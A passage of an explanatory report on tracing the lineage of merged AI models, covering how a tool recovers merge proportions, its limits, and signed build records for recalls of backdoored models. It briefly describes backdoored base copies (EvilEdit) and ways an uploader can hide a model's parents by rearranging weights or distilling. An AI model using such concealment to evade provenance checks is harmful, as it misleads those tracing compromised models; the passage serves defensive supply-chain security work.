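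The program can also estimate the proportions of a merge. It subtracts the common base from the merged weights and from each candidate parent, then looks for the mixture of the parents' changes that best matches the merged model's changes. Without the subtraction, many different mixtures would fit about equally well, because parents with a common base are almost identical. The changes each parent learned usually point in different directions, so their proportions are easier to tell apart.

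A toy model with two weights shows how a merge's proportions can be recovered. The base is (10, 10), the parents are (11, 10) and (10, 11), and a published merge is (10.7, 10.3). Subtracting the base leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the parents and (0.7, 0.3) for the merge, so the proportions must have been 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second.

The best test used Monarch-7B, a merge whose maker had published its recipe.

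| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published share | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Recovered share | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

The estimates are very close, yet the program labelled the model "ambiguous" rather than a merge. Two of the parents had learned nearly the same weight changes, and the merging method had added noise by randomly dropping some of each parent's changes. Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately set a strict threshold because an ordinary fine-tune can look a little like a merge of two related models, and they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

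The program also needs a list of candidate parents. When the developers left out the true parent of one model, the program assigned a 44% share to a grandparent. This is less of a problem in a recall, because the backdoor report identifies the most important candidate. The company could test a merge of unknown parentage against Ink and the other most likely parents.

The arithmetic should apply to image checkpoints merged by weighted averaging, but Bin Adil and Aamir tested only language models. Backdoors create another problem, because EvilEdit changes 2.2% of the denoiser's weights and a sabotaged copy of a popular base would therefore be nearly identical to the original. In one of modelDNA's own tests, the program classified a light fine-tune as a compressed copy because it was so close to its parent. Every honest derivative of the clean base would probably look like a descendant of the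 sabotaged copy as well. A digest can distinguish the two base files, but only a record made when somebody builds a derivative can show which one they used.

An uploader can also hide a model's parents by rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour. This defeats most direct comparisons, although modelDNA includes one measurement designed to withstand it. Training a new model to imitate an old one's output leaves no trace of the old model in the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses how well each model predicts particular texts instead of its weights, because a child inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. That method, too, is for language models.

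### Signed build records

A better solution is to record a model's parents while making it, in a form that nobody can alter later. In a signed build record, whoever runs the merge signs a list of the inputs' digests, the settings and the output's digest. For Cards, with $h$ for a digest, it would be

$$\text{Sign}\big(h(\text{Wash}),\; h(\text{Ink}),\; h(\text{Fine}),\; \text{settings},\; h(\text{Cards})\big)$$

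The signature proves who made this statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true, because the signer could have listed these files but used different ones. A record is more convincing if an independent service ran the merge and signed the result, since the uploader couldn't have swapped the inputs.

A sceptic can also check the record of a merge without trusting anyone. Merging is ordinary arithmetic, so they can repeat it with the same inputs, program and settings and compare the result. The digests should match if the software is identical, although a date in the file's header would change the digest, and a method that drops weights at random also needs the same random seed. Few people could repeat a training run to check its record.

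An accurate record would still not have protected the card company, because Ink had the backdoor and the record would have correctly listed Ink's digest. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output. Its sample record for training data includes a poison-screening field that reports zero flagged documents. The signature on that record would show that the issuer reported a clean result, but not that the screening was effective.

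Sharif's proposal has a record for quantisation, which lists the digests of the original and converted files and the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer could be a sign of tampering. The record would help with popular conversions like abenzerps's version of Qwen-Image. But the proposal has no record for merging. It was also one person's draft, not an agreed standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

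Other work is at a similarly early stage. *AIBoMGen* describes a tool that creates an inventory during training, so the developer doesn't have to write one afterwards. It notes that few people use AI inventories, because they take effort to maintain and the tools are immature. It also found no built-in support for recording a model's origins on widely used training services such as Google Colab and Kaggle Notebooks.

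Merging programs may be the easiest place to start recording lineage. They already handle the parents, the coefficients and the finished file, so they could write the record without user input. Horwitz and colleagues found that many merges on Hugging Face come from a few popular libraries, which usually list the parents in the model card. Adding the full digest of each parent would make those cards far more useful in a recall.
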